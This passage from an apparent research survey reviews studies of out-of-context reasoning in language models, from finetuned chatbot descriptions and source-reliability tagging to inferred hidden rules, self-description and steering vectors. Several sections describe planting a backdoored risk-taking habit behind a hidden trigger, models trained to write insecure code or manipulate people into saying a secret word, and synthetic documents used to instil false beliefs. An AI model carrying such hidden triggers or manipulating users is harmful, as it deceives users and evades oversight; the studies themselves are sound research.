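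The average rose with size, from 10% for the smallest GPT-3 to 37% for the largest. Berglund and colleagues found the same trend with ten other tasks, which they chose by an automatic procedure. Some of this improvement comes from larger models being better at the tasks themselves, since they also do better when the instruction is in the prompt. Accuracy with the instruction in the prompt was higher than accuracy with remembered descriptions at every size, and it rose faster between 6.7 and 175 billion weights.

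### Recalling a description without acting on it

A model might fail to act as Pangolin because it never learned the description, or because it learned it but cannot use it. To distinguish these cases, Berglund and colleagues asked the models what each chatbot does, using questions absent from training. After training on enough rewordings of the descriptions, even the smallest GPT-3 recalled them about as well as the largest, but it was much worse at acting on them.

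A lookup table would behave this way. It could return the sentence about Raccoon when asked about Raccoon, but it could not use that sentence to answer "cold" when the input is "hot". So lookup describes fairly well what finetuning on descriptions achieved in the smallest models.

The harder version of the test required the model to combine information from two documents. The prompt referred to the chatbot only by its maker or by a feature, such as "the AI assistant with a 64k context window". Some finetuning documents linked this alias to Pangolin, and others linked Pangolin to German, but none linked the alias to German. LLaMA-13B had the best average score, 9%, and scores on most tasks were close to zero.

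The exception was German. With one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered most questions in German, even though the prompt shared no keywords with the description of the task. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this, and it is hard to see what else would. But the ability is fragile because it depends heavily on the prompt's wording. GPT-3-175B never answered in German in the easier test, where the prompt was worded differently and named Pangolin directly.

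The 9% is also a poor guide to current models. Evans, who led the chatbot experiments, now says GPT-3 is much weaker than recent models at reasoning that combines several facts.

### Completing a familiar phrase

There is a less impressive way to succeed as Aardvark. Suppose the input is "Australia". The scoring program accepted any reply that contained the right number, so "+61" and "The calling code is +61" both counted. Yet a model could produce the longer reply in two easy steps:

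1. Hundreds of finetuning sentences put "Aardvark" near "calling code", so the model writes "The calling code is".
2. Pretraining has taught it how a sentence about Australia's calling code continues, so it writes "+61".

The model has in effect written the instruction into its own prompt and then followed it. Step 1 needs only an association between a name and a phrase.

Berglund and colleagues read ten replies per task and found none that recited the description first. That is a small sample, and they may not have recognized a reply beginning "The calling code is" as a recitation. A stricter test would accept only the bare number. This objection is weaker for Pangolin, because a reply that is in German from its first word has no English phrase before it that could have prompted the answer.

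No finetuning document contained Australia's code, so even on the least generous reading, the model did something that a lookup table of its finetuning text could not. It is still unclear whether the description guided the answer through the model's internal computation or only through words the model had already written.

The experiment is also limited because all seven tasks were familiar to GPT-3. Its pretraining data included many examples of German, opposites and calling codes, so the model only had to learn from the description which known behaviour went with a new name. A function vector similarly selects a task the model can already perform. Berglund and colleagues say a harder test would use tasks with no examples in pretraining.

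### A description that changes what a model learns next

A weak tendency to act on a description can have large effects if later training rewards it. Berglund and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning. They first finetuned LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions, then prompted it to write film reviews as Pangolin and rewarded each reply y by

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × german(y).

Here sentiment(y) runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for more positive reviews, and german(y) is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise. An English reply therefore earned at most 1, and a German reply at least 10. Nothing in the prompt, including the film question, hinted at this.

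The control model went through the same two stages, but was finetuned on text without the descriptions of Pangolin. It learned to write increasingly positive reviews in English, and its reward levelled off at 0.95. After 500 training steps, the model finetuned on the descriptions answered in German 88% of the time and had an average reward of 9.16. These figures are averages over 50 runs of each kind.

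Without the control, the result would show very little. Reinforcement learning is good at finding whatever earns reward, and it might have led the model to German without the descriptions of Pangolin. The finetuning text also included a chatbot that speaks French, which might have made foreign languages in general more likely. Both were also true of the control model, which never discovered German, so the descriptions of Pangolin must have caused the result.

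However, the gap between 0.95 and 9.16 does not measure how strongly a description affects behaviour, because the description produced only the first few German replies, which the reward then reinforced. Reinforcement learning can only reward replies that the model produces. If the model answers in German with probability p, the first German reply comes after about 1/p attempts. In the earlier test, LLaMA-7B replied in German as Pangolin 9% of the time, or about once in 11 attempts. The conditions were slightly different here, but at a similar rate the model would soon produce a German reply for training to reinforce, whereas at one in a million it probably never would.

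After this training, the model also answered in German slightly more often when playing other chatbots, but this effect was at least roughly ten times smaller. Berglund and colleagues conclude that the descriptions were crucial for finding the high reward, but that the model ignored them once the reward had shaped its behaviour.

### Learning which source to rely on

Every description so far was accurate, but ordinary training text contains contradictory statements. A model that gave them all equal weight would learn an inconsistent mixture.

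Berglund and colleagues invented 60 chatbots and wrote finetuning text in which two fictitious news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the text also included descriptions with no source, which agreed with one of the two. The researchers then asked GPT-3-175B what the other 20 chatbots do.

| How often TechNews was right about the 40 | How often the model gave TechNews's version for the other 20 |
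|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

In this test, the model had to compare documents to learn which source was usually right, then apply this to chatbots for which it had no such evidence. But it only had to recall a description. Early results were inconclusive when the model also had to act as the chatbot.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model's experience of a source changes how it later learns from that source. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and finetuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages.

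In the first stage, the model trained on definitions of aliases and on questions and answers about them. A definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random strings that had no meaning from pretraining. One tag always came with true definitions and the other with false ones. Here "qwerty" marked a true definition, so the answer to a question about what xyz did was "queen". If a false definition paired abc with Socrates, the answers about abc fitted somebody else, such as a person who had lived in the UK.

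The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the other. The model then answered questions about these aliases. The definitions compared were all true, but the model answered more questions correctly when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger when the question asked only for the name behind an alias.

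The second stage had no questions to answer, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The model also learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so it had apparently stored both, but it made more use of those from the source that had been right before. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning because the model has learned something about how to learn, although no part of the training algorithm was designed for that.

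They also varied how reliable the tags were. The model ignored the tags when each was right half the time, but relied too much on the better tag when it was right 95% of the time. It adopted the occasional false definition with the better tag more readily than a true one with the worse tag, even though the first-stage answers contradicted the false definition.

### Why a tag might change later learning

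Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss several explanations, and one concerns the direction of the training updates. A small training step on a definition d, with step size η, changes the loss on a question q by about

−η ∇L(q) · ∇L(d),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, as in influence functions. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model learns to predict the definition and its answers stay as they were. The researchers measured this after the first stage, using new definitions that the model had not yet trained on. The gradients of definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with those of their questions.

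That describes the effect more precisely but does not explain how the alignment arises. Training on small batches of text is known to have a side effect: it tends to favour weights where the gradients of different batches agree. The researchers suspect this is the cause. The effect faded as they increased the batch size and practically disappeared when each step used all the data, but the model's accuracy on everything else also fell, so the test was inconclusive.

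Another possibility is selective retrieval, in which the model stores definitions with different tags in slightly different places and learns in the first stage to retrieve mainly from where the reliable ones are. This would be a kind of lookup, but the model would have learned which entries to use. If the model checked the tag while answering, a probe should be able to read the tag from its internal state. The probes failed with the standard word order, so the model probably does not check the tag, but it could still have learned to retrieve selectively.

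One could also say the tags acquired meanings, roughly "is" and "is not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this description insightful but point out that it would not have predicted the result, because no training question required the model to apply those meanings to new aliases.

One of their findings fits none of these accounts well. The model answered questions about the name behind an alias better when the definition had a third tag, which it had not seen before, than when the definition had the reliable tag. A model that had only learned to discount the unreliable tag should have treated the other two alike. The researchers could not explain this result, and it did not occur when they trained on all the data in a single stage.

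The effect also depended on word order, appearing only when the name came last in the definition. This is related to the reversal curse. The effect was found outside language too, in a small transformer trained from scratch on number puzzles and in a network that classifies images of digits.

A plain warning seems to work less well than a track record. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models trained on machine-written documents that contain false claims. Some of the documents opened with a notice that they were synthetic and meant to make the model believe something false. The models easily recognised such documents as untrustworthy when shown them in a prompt and asked directly, but training on them still made the models more likely to treat the contents as true. The notices weakened this effect substantially only for egregious falsehoods.

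### Descriptions against demonstrations

A description can also conflict with behaviour shown in the training text. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) finetuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B on 24 demonstrations in which an assistant helped people with broken objects, starting with "Sure", and refused to help with ailing body parts, starting with "Sorry". The finetuning text also included descriptions, each in 200 wordings, of how chatbots should handle certain objects and body parts missing from the demonstrations. Some of these descriptions went against the pattern, for example by stating that chatbots should answer questions about hips.

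To measure the effect of a description that favours helping, they compared this model with one finetuned on the demonstrations alone:

effect = log [p(Sure) / p(Sorry)] with descriptions − log [p(Sure) / p(Sorry)] without.

Meinke and Evans reversed the sign for descriptions that favour refusing. The average effect was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. They equate this with a rise from 1% to 3% in the probability of giving medical advice, but an effect of 0.58 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise 1% to only 1.8%. Either way, the model still refused almost every time.

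The second experiment used short profiles of teachers. In the demonstrations, 80% of teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women, or the reverse. The descriptions made the opposite claim about a country that the demonstrations left out, for example that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. A fuzzy lookup over the demonstrations would treat Italy like France and Spain and predict 20% women. A model that followed the description would predict around 90%.

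| Effect of the descriptions | GPT-3, 0.4 billion weights | GPT-3, 175 billion | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.31 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Prompt names the capital city instead of the country | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Descriptions name only cities, prompt names the country | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Descriptions avoid the words "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |

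Starting from 20%, an effect of 0.52 gives 30% women and an effect of 1.46 gives 52%. So the largest GPT-3 mostly followed the demonstrations, while Llama-2-7B was about halfway between the two.

The lower rows of the table test whether the models were just matching words, and the models seem to have taken some account of what the descriptions stated. If "Italy" often occurs near "female" in the descriptions, a model might produce "Female" after "Italy" without using the meaning of any sentence. But the descriptions of Italy also shifted predictions for Rome, which they did not mention, and nearly all of the effects were statistically significant. About half of the descriptions also made their point by denial, such as "There are scarcely any male teachers". Word association alone would have pushed the model towards "male" in those cases, roughly cancelling out the effect of the other descriptions.

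Some of Llama-2-7B's outputs looked like inexact lookup of stored text. When asked for a profile of a teacher from a country that its training data only described, the model sometimes repeated a description of that country's teachers instead.

Meinke and Evans expected larger models to rely more on descriptions, given the trend in the chatbot test, but they found little sign of this. The effect grew only from 0.31 to 0.52 while GPT-3's size increased more than 400-fold. The two results are compatible because the chatbot test measures whether a model can act on a description when nothing in training opposes it. A larger model may get better at this while also getting better at picking up the pattern in the demonstrations.

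Descriptions of rainy or sunny months shifted GPT-3's weather reports by 0.34 in log-odds, enough to raise a 20% chance of rain to 26%. Descriptions had no measurable effect in a version where the weather alternated between even and odd years.

### Working back from behaviour to description

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reversed the original test, using Pangolin and Albatross again with two newer OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They finetuned the models on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot. They then gave the models a conversation in which the assistant's earlier replies were, for example, in German, and asked the assistant its name. To answer correctly, a model had to connect the behaviour to the chatbot's description and infer the name from that.

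After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, up from an already high 49% with no replies to go on. It failed with Albatross, which gave wrong yes-or-no answers in this experiment, and with a new chatbot, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. Seeing Axolotl's replies made GPT-4o less likely to give that name. GPT-4o mini failed with all three. One success in six attempts is a modest result, but models without the finetuning never gave any of the names.

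In an experiment similar to the one with rewards for German, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more words that begin with vowels. If they had first trained it on descriptions of Axolotl, such words made up half of its replies after four rounds. Without the descriptions, reaching half took all seven rounds. For GPT-4o mini, the descriptions made no significant difference.

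Imran and colleagues offer two explanations for the success with Pangolin. GPT-4o may take two internal steps, from German replies to the description "answers in German" and from that description to the name. Or finetuning may have placed the name and the description so close together in the model's internal representations that anything German brings up "Pangolin", which would be a fuzzy lookup by meaning. If someone asks which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, a model that reasons in steps could rule out Pangolin, while one that relies on association would tend to name it anyway.

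## Inferring an unstated rule from scattered training examples

The finetuning text about Pangolin stated what the chatbot does. A harder test leaves out the rule and gives the model only evidence for it. Suppose a model trains on hundreds of separate documents, each giving one fine from the Marrow Street library, and is then asked for the library's daily rate. A fuzzy lookup could estimate new fines by blending the stored ones, but it would have no stored answer about the rate.

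### Separating the evidence from the test

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. They define each task by a hidden state z and two procedures that generate text from it:

training documents d₁, …, dₙ ~ φ_T(z), and test questions Q ~ φ_E(z),

where "~" means "drawn from". In the library case, z is the daily rate, φ_T writes individual fines and φ_E writes questions about the rate. The test questions differ in form from the training documents, and the prompt contains none of those documents. A model could therefore learn to imitate φ_T perfectly and still fail on φ_E.

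The researchers finetuned GPT-3.5 on five tasks and GPT-4 on all of them except Functions.

| Task | Example of a hidden state | One training document | A test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | The distance from City 50337 to Sydney is 16,900 km | What food is common in City 50337? |
| Functions | A code name stands for 3x + 2 | The value at x = 19 is 59 | What is the definition? |
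| Mixture of Functions | The functions in use are x − 1 and 3x | Three inputs and their values under one of the two | Which functions are in use? |
| Coins | A coin lands heads 70% of the time | The coin landed heads | Is the chance of heads 0.7 or 0.8? |
| Parity Learning | Eight variables are each 0 or 1 | The sum of four of them is odd | What is the value of this variable? |

A model might say "Paris" because Paris is a popular guess, so for most questions the researchers set a baseline. They measured how often the finetuned model gave the same answer to other prompts of the same type, such as questions about a different code number. A model that called every city Paris would score no better than this baseline.

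### Naming a city from its distances

The Locations task had five hidden cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 5,045 documents about each, which gave its distance or compass direction from a known city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not just pick a nearby one. The researchers also added random errors of up to 200 km so that the distances would not match published ones.

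The distance from one known place puts an unknown city on a circle around that place. The distance from a second place narrows it to two points, and the distance from a third leaves only one. None of the training documents required this geometry, yet when asked directly, the finetuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average. Another question, which also required knowing the city's country, had them choose among five foods, four of them from nearby countries. They assigned 57% probability to the right food.

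The models could also predict distances to new, faraway cities, with an average error of 283 km. This is weaker evidence than naming the city behind the code, because a model might predict distances nearly as well by blending the stored distances to neighbouring cities. No training document connects the city's name with the code.

However, every prompt, in training and in testing, included an explanation that a GPS company gives real cities code numbers, so the models only had to infer which city each number stood for. The five cities are also famous. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish London from Paris, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The distances seem to have helped it choose among places that were already prominent in its pretraining text.

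### Describing a function from its values

The Functions task used 19 functions with random six-letter names. A typical training document was a short Python program that printed one function's value at one input. There were only 198 possible inputs, and GPT-3.5 saw each about 13 times per function. GPT-3.5 wrote correct Python definitions for most of the simple functions. A table with 198 entries per function could supply every printed value, but it would not contain any definitions.

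The model could also find an input that produces a given output. This is weaker evidence than giving a definition, since a program could do the same by searching a table backwards. The result is still notable because models often fail to recall a fact in the opposite order from their training text. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model had identified the function and had already learned in pretraining how to invert it.

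Simple functions such as x + 14 are common in ordinary code, so the researchers repeated the experiment with constants up to about 1,000. GPT-3.5 could still define functions such as x + 883.

The failures followed no obvious pattern. *Connecting the Dots* reports that the model defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign that it could define x + 5. It often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so it had apparently learned that the function adds a constant, but not which one. It also struggled with functions that multiply and then add, such as −5x + 3. Questions that combined two functions were harder still. The model beat the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one function to the other's output, and by 20% when it had to add or subtract their outputs, even though it had been trained on such combinations of other functions.

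### Evidence that is noisy, indirect or nameless

A code name gives a model something to associate with what it learns. The Mixture of Functions task removed the name. Each finetuning run used two of five functions, and each document gave three inputs and their outputs under one of the two, without naming it. GPT-3.5 did poorly at identifying the exact pair but still beat the baseline, and it also beat the baseline at saying how many functions there were. A name therefore helps but is not essential, although the model may have associated the information with the distinctive format of the prompts instead.

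In the Coins task, each document recorded a single flip, so the model had to combine many documents to tell whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. After n flips, the share of heads typically differs from the true probability by about 0.43/√n. The midpoint between the two probabilities, 0.75, is 0.05 from each. To be right 90% of the time, this gap has to be about 1.28 times the typical difference, so √n = 1.28 × 0.43 / 0.05 ≈ 11 and n is about 121. The researchers' exact calculation gives 122.

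All the models preferred the answer 0.8, but those trained on the 0.8 coin preferred it more strongly. The strength of this preference let the researchers identify which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models also exaggerated the bias, giving heads a probability of over 90% when the coin had landed heads 80% of the time in training. A table that counted outcomes would have returned 80%, so the models were doing something other than counting, though it made them less accurate here.

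In Parity Learning, most documents don't reveal any variable's value on their own, so the model has to combine several sums to find one. But the researchers let a variable appear more than once in a sum, and in about 18% of five-term sums the repeats cancel and leave a single variable. For instance, X + X + Y + Y + Z is odd exactly when Z is 1. GPT-3.5 assigned the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

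GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models trained on. On three of them, GPT-4 was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage came from applying what it had learned to other questions.

### Whether the model consults stored examples

Lookup could still explain the model's answers about City 50337 if the model memorises the distances, retrieves them when asked, and works out the answer from them. To test how plausible this is, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the training documents into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been finetuned, and did not let it write out any reasoning. On average, it did worse than the finetuned models on every task, and it essentially failed at Locations, Coins and Parity Learning.

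If a model cannot infer the city from documents in its prompt, it is unlikely to infer it from memories of those documents while making a single prediction. The researchers conclude that the models probably learned the hidden state during finetuning. Evans similarly suggests that some of the reasoning may happen during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data. For example, storing the rule "x + 14" takes much less room than storing 198 of its values.

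The comparison is somewhat uneven because the finetuned models had seen thousands of relevant documents. But going from 10 to 200 documents in the prompt made little difference, so quantity alone may not explain the gap. The researchers also chose tasks that suited finetuning, and models answered some questions about combining functions better with the documents in the prompt. GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 at reading city locations from the prompt, but still worse than a finetuned model. The experiment therefore makes on-the-spot inference unlikely for GPT-3.5, but it doesn't show that models generally learn better from training than from prompts.

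### Models that describe their own habits

The unstated rule can also be a habit of the model itself. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues finetuned models to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. Evans recounts that the models then described themselves as risk-loving, although the training data never mentioned risk. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that replied "Risk-seeking" when asked about its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries.

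Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-2-9B. They asked the model three kinds of question:

- whether it prefers risk or safety, in one word;
- how it thinks its finetuning changed its choices between lotteries;
- how inclined it is to take risks, from 0 (completely averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking).

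All of its answers fitted the trained habit. The researchers also repeated two of Betley and colleagues' other experiments. In one, a model trained to write code with security flaws had to rate how secure its code was. In the other, a model trained to manipulate people into saying a secret word had to reveal that word, for example by defining it.

A model can easily produce a single correct label like "risk-seeking" through loose association. Plunkett and colleagues tested for more detailed reports in an experiment described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness*. They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes of the options. The models could then report those weights accurately without looking at their own choices.

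### Finetuning as one added vector

The change that finetuning makes to a model can be much simpler than these results suggest. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that finetuning often did little more than add a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model's internal state towards some concept. They studied Gemma 3 12B on Locations, Functions, the choice between risky and safe options, and a version of the risk task with a hidden trigger.

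They used LoRA, whose small set of added weights consists of two matrices, A and B. If W stands for a layer's original weights, the layer's output changes, apart from a scaling constant, from Wx to

Wx + BAx.

If the adapter BA has rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so Ax is a single number. With B = (2, −1), the adapter adds (6, −3) when Ax is 3 and (1, −0.5) when Ax is 0.5. What it adds varies in size but always lies along the same line. Wang and colleagues used rank 64, which allows 64 independent directions, so the method did not force the adapter to use only one. Their investigation of what the adapter did had four steps.

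1. They put the adapter in a single layer. For risky and safe choices, this worked as well as adapting every layer. For functions and cities it worked better, probably because the larger adapter overfitted the training task.
2. They recorded the vectors that the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson before Trafalgar. They compared each pair of vectors u and v by cosine similarity, (u · v) / (|u||v|), which is 1 or −1 for parallel vectors. Ignoring the sign, nearly all the similarities were close to 1.
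3. They extracted this shared direction and added it to the original model as a fixed vector, without the adapter. The model again answered the test questions, though less reliably than with the adapter.
4. They trained a steering vector from scratch. On the tasks without a trigger, it did as well as the adapters or better.

The second step shows that the adapter pushes along one line. Cosine similarity ignores length, so this step doesn't show whether the push is always the same size. The third and fourth steps provide evidence that a push of fixed size can be enough.

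Bozoukov and colleagues found the same on the other self-description tasks. Their figures show how often the model's answers described the trained behaviour.

| Trained behaviour | Rank 32, all layers | Rank 1, one layer | Vector trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Getting someone to say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
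| Getting someone to say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The closest thing to a control for these percentages is a test in which the researchers added a vector from the wrong task. Only 10% to 11% of answers then described the model as risk-seeking, and 18% to 22% described its code as insecure.

### What the vector relies on

Wang and colleagues propose that the original model already represents the relevant concept, and that many of its circuits use this representation. Finetuning finds a vector that pushes the internal state towards that concept. For the model trained to choose safely, the ten tokens most similar to the vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reducing in Chinese and Kannada, but also "clarinet". This looks more like a general concept of caution than a list of safe choices. The vector for Tokyo, however, resembled no meaningful set of words.

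If this account is right, it is evidence against the view that the model stores its answers as a table of separate entries. In such a table, changing the entries for choices between lotteries would not change the entry for "Do you prefer risk or safety?", but in Gemma, one vector changed both the choices and the answer to that question.

A defender of lookup can reply that finetuning may have added just one entry. In the Functions and Locations tasks, the researchers added the trained vector only at the tokens of the code name, which is close to adding a table entry with the code name as its key and a concept as its value. Pretraining supplied everything else, including how to define a function and what people eat in France. The x + 883 result does not refute this, because GPT-3.5 could presumably already work with that function when someone wrote it out.

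Both descriptions seem partly right. The model inferred which concept fit thousands of separate observations, although no document contained it. But the experiments do not show that finetuning built a rule the model could not represent before. How the later layers turn such a concept into an answer is a separate question.

Several directions can apparently have the same effect on the answers, so the idea of a single existing representation may also be too simple. If City 12345 has come to mean London, the learned vector should resemble the difference between the internal states for "London" and for the code name. This difference does work as a steering vector in early layers, but the learned vectors were very different from it. Retraining from a different random start also produced quite different vectors.

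A vector can also improve a model without representing much of a concept. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*) trained steering vectors with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks and recovered a large part of the gain from full finetuning. The last-layer vector worked mainly by making the answer more likely to start with tokens such as "To" and "Step". So a small change that raises scores is weak evidence of a shared concept unless it also affects quite different questions, as the risk vector did.

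### A habit with a hidden trigger

In the fourth task, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks when the prompt contained a trigger and to avoid them otherwise. Researchers call such a hidden condition a backdoor. The models trained with adapters and those trained with vectors both learned the behaviour almost perfectly, including on new examples. But when the researchers asked about the backdoor, both did worse than the original model. Betley and colleagues had got better results on this task with different models.

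Because the adapters failed too, we cannot tell from this task whether describing a conditional habit takes more than a steering vector. The results do show that a model can apply a rule to new cases without being able to report it.

It was also surprising that a fixed vector could produce conditional behaviour, because the researchers added it at the last token whether or not the trigger was present. They suggest that the vector changes the attention heads' queries at the last token so that they match keys at the trigger, if there is one, and retrieve information that favours risk. When they restored the original queries in every layer, the trigger no longer worked. This evidence is preliminary, but it fits the way attention heads retrieve information from earlier tokens.

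### When choices and self-descriptions come apart

*Emergent Introspective Awareness* takes the risk vector as evidence that models describe their habits partly by introspection, that is, by detecting something about their own internal state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also suggests a link, but notes that when finetuning trains only a vector, models can only sometimes still describe their habits. A simpler explanation is that a push towards "risk" makes both risky choices and the word "risk-seeking" more likely, without the model having to observe itself.

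If that explanation is right, a vector that changes a model's choices should usually change its self-description too. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, using four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The models filled in two psychological questionnaires and played two gambling games, one that involved turning over cards and one that involved pumping up a balloon. The researchers made vectors from several sources and compared their effects with those of random vectors.

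| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

(Median effects, in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors. The researchers counted an effect only above 3.5.)

Vectors made from instructions to take or avoid risks in a game changed both a model's choices and its descriptions of itself. But they kept only 32% of their effect on choices once the researchers removed superficial cues, such as a preference for larger quantities. The vectors that changed choices were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-descriptions. The researchers could often make a model take more risks while describing itself as more cautious, or the reverse, by combining one vector of each kind with opposite signs.

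This is a serious problem for the idea that one concept of risk determines both what models choose and what they say about themselves. But it may not contradict the earlier results. The vectors from a model's own choices kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so they probably captured something narrow, like turning over more cards. Wang and colleagues trained on many different scenarios, where a narrow cue would have helped less and a general concept more. Training vectors on equally varied scenarios and then testing them in the two games would help test this explanation.

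Bozoukov and colleagues likewise found that their vectors for risky choices and insecure code were nearly unrelated. They suggest that models adopt separate "self-aware personas" for different domains. But one would expect the same result if each vector represented only its own concept and the original model could already answer questions about itself.

Models also describe themselves much less reliably when the question doesn't point to the relevant trait. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained various habits into models, then asked general questions such as whether they had any unusual characteristics. Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights reported the habit less than 10% of the time. The researchers then trained an additional adapter across many such models to make each one describe its own habit. With this adapter, the 14-billion-weight models reported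 77.3% of the habits that were not used in the adapter's training. The finetuned weights therefore contained usable information about the habits, but the models rarely reported it without the adapter.

Models seem to know little about their ordinary behaviour that is specific to themselves. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24. Asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" instead gave a correlation of 0.28. The newest models were no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

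## How a stored fact becomes an answer inside the model

Finetuning could make a code name stand for Paris, but layers the model already had turned "Paris" into an answer about food. Researchers have studied these layers by following single facts through a model, from the prompt to the predicted word. One part of this process looks a lot like a lookup table.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

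Besides its attention heads, each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward layer, which processes the internal state at each token separately. The feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, observed that each of them computes

output = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ.

Here x is the internal state at a token, kᵢ is a key, vᵢ is the value stored with that key, and f turns negative numbers into zero. The better x matches kᵢ, the more of vᵢ the layer adds to its output. The keys and values in a feed-forward layer are weights that stay fixed after training, whereas attention heads compute their keys and values from each prompt.

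Geva and colleagues examined a model with 247 million weights trained on Wikipedia articles. Each of its 16 layers has 4,096 key-value pairs. For ten keys in each layer, they found the 25 pieces of training text that matched each key best and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the matching texts often ended with the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows.

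The values were less like stored answers. In the upper layers, the word a value promoted most was the word that came next in the training text that best matched the memory for at most about 3.5% of memories. That is thousands of times the rate expected by chance, but far below the rate a lookup table of training texts would give. In the lower layers the rate was close to zero, perhaps because those layers represent words differently.

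A typical prompt also activates hundreds of memories in each layer, and the layer adds up their values. The sum can favour a word that no single memory favours. Suppose the prompt is "For late books, the library charges a", and each memory's value gives scores to three possible next words:

| Memory | Match with the prompt | "book" | "price" | "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about libraries | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
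| Text about charging money | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Text about football | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer's output | | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Geva and colleagues found that in every layer, for at least 68% of prompts, the layer as a whole favoured a word that none of its memories ranked first. Many of the exceptions were easy predictions, with 60% involving a common word such as "the" or "of" and 43% involving a prompt of fewer than five tokens.

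A feed-forward layer is therefore a kind of fuzzy lookup, but its entries are patterns rather than training texts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these entries with the output of sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break an internal state into meaningful parts. It finds the entries nearly as easy to interpret.

The model's layers are also stacked, which is a bigger difference from a table. A lookup table takes the prompt as its key, but a feed-forward layer takes an internal state that earlier layers have already changed, so the result of one lookup helps determine the next. Chained lookups can carry out a computation. For example, field-programmable gate arrays are computer chips made largely of tiny lookup tables, which engineers can connect into almost any digital circuit. So finding tables among a model's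 parts doesn't show that the whole model is a table.

### From a subject to one of its attributes

To see how a whole model recalls a fact, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. They used about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Here Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation, and the attribute to recall is Apple. The models typically found the attribute in three steps:

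1. Early feed-forward layers add many facts about the subject to the internal state at its last token, "Music".
2. The relation, "is owned by", reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick "Apple" out of the information at "Music", and copy it to the last token.

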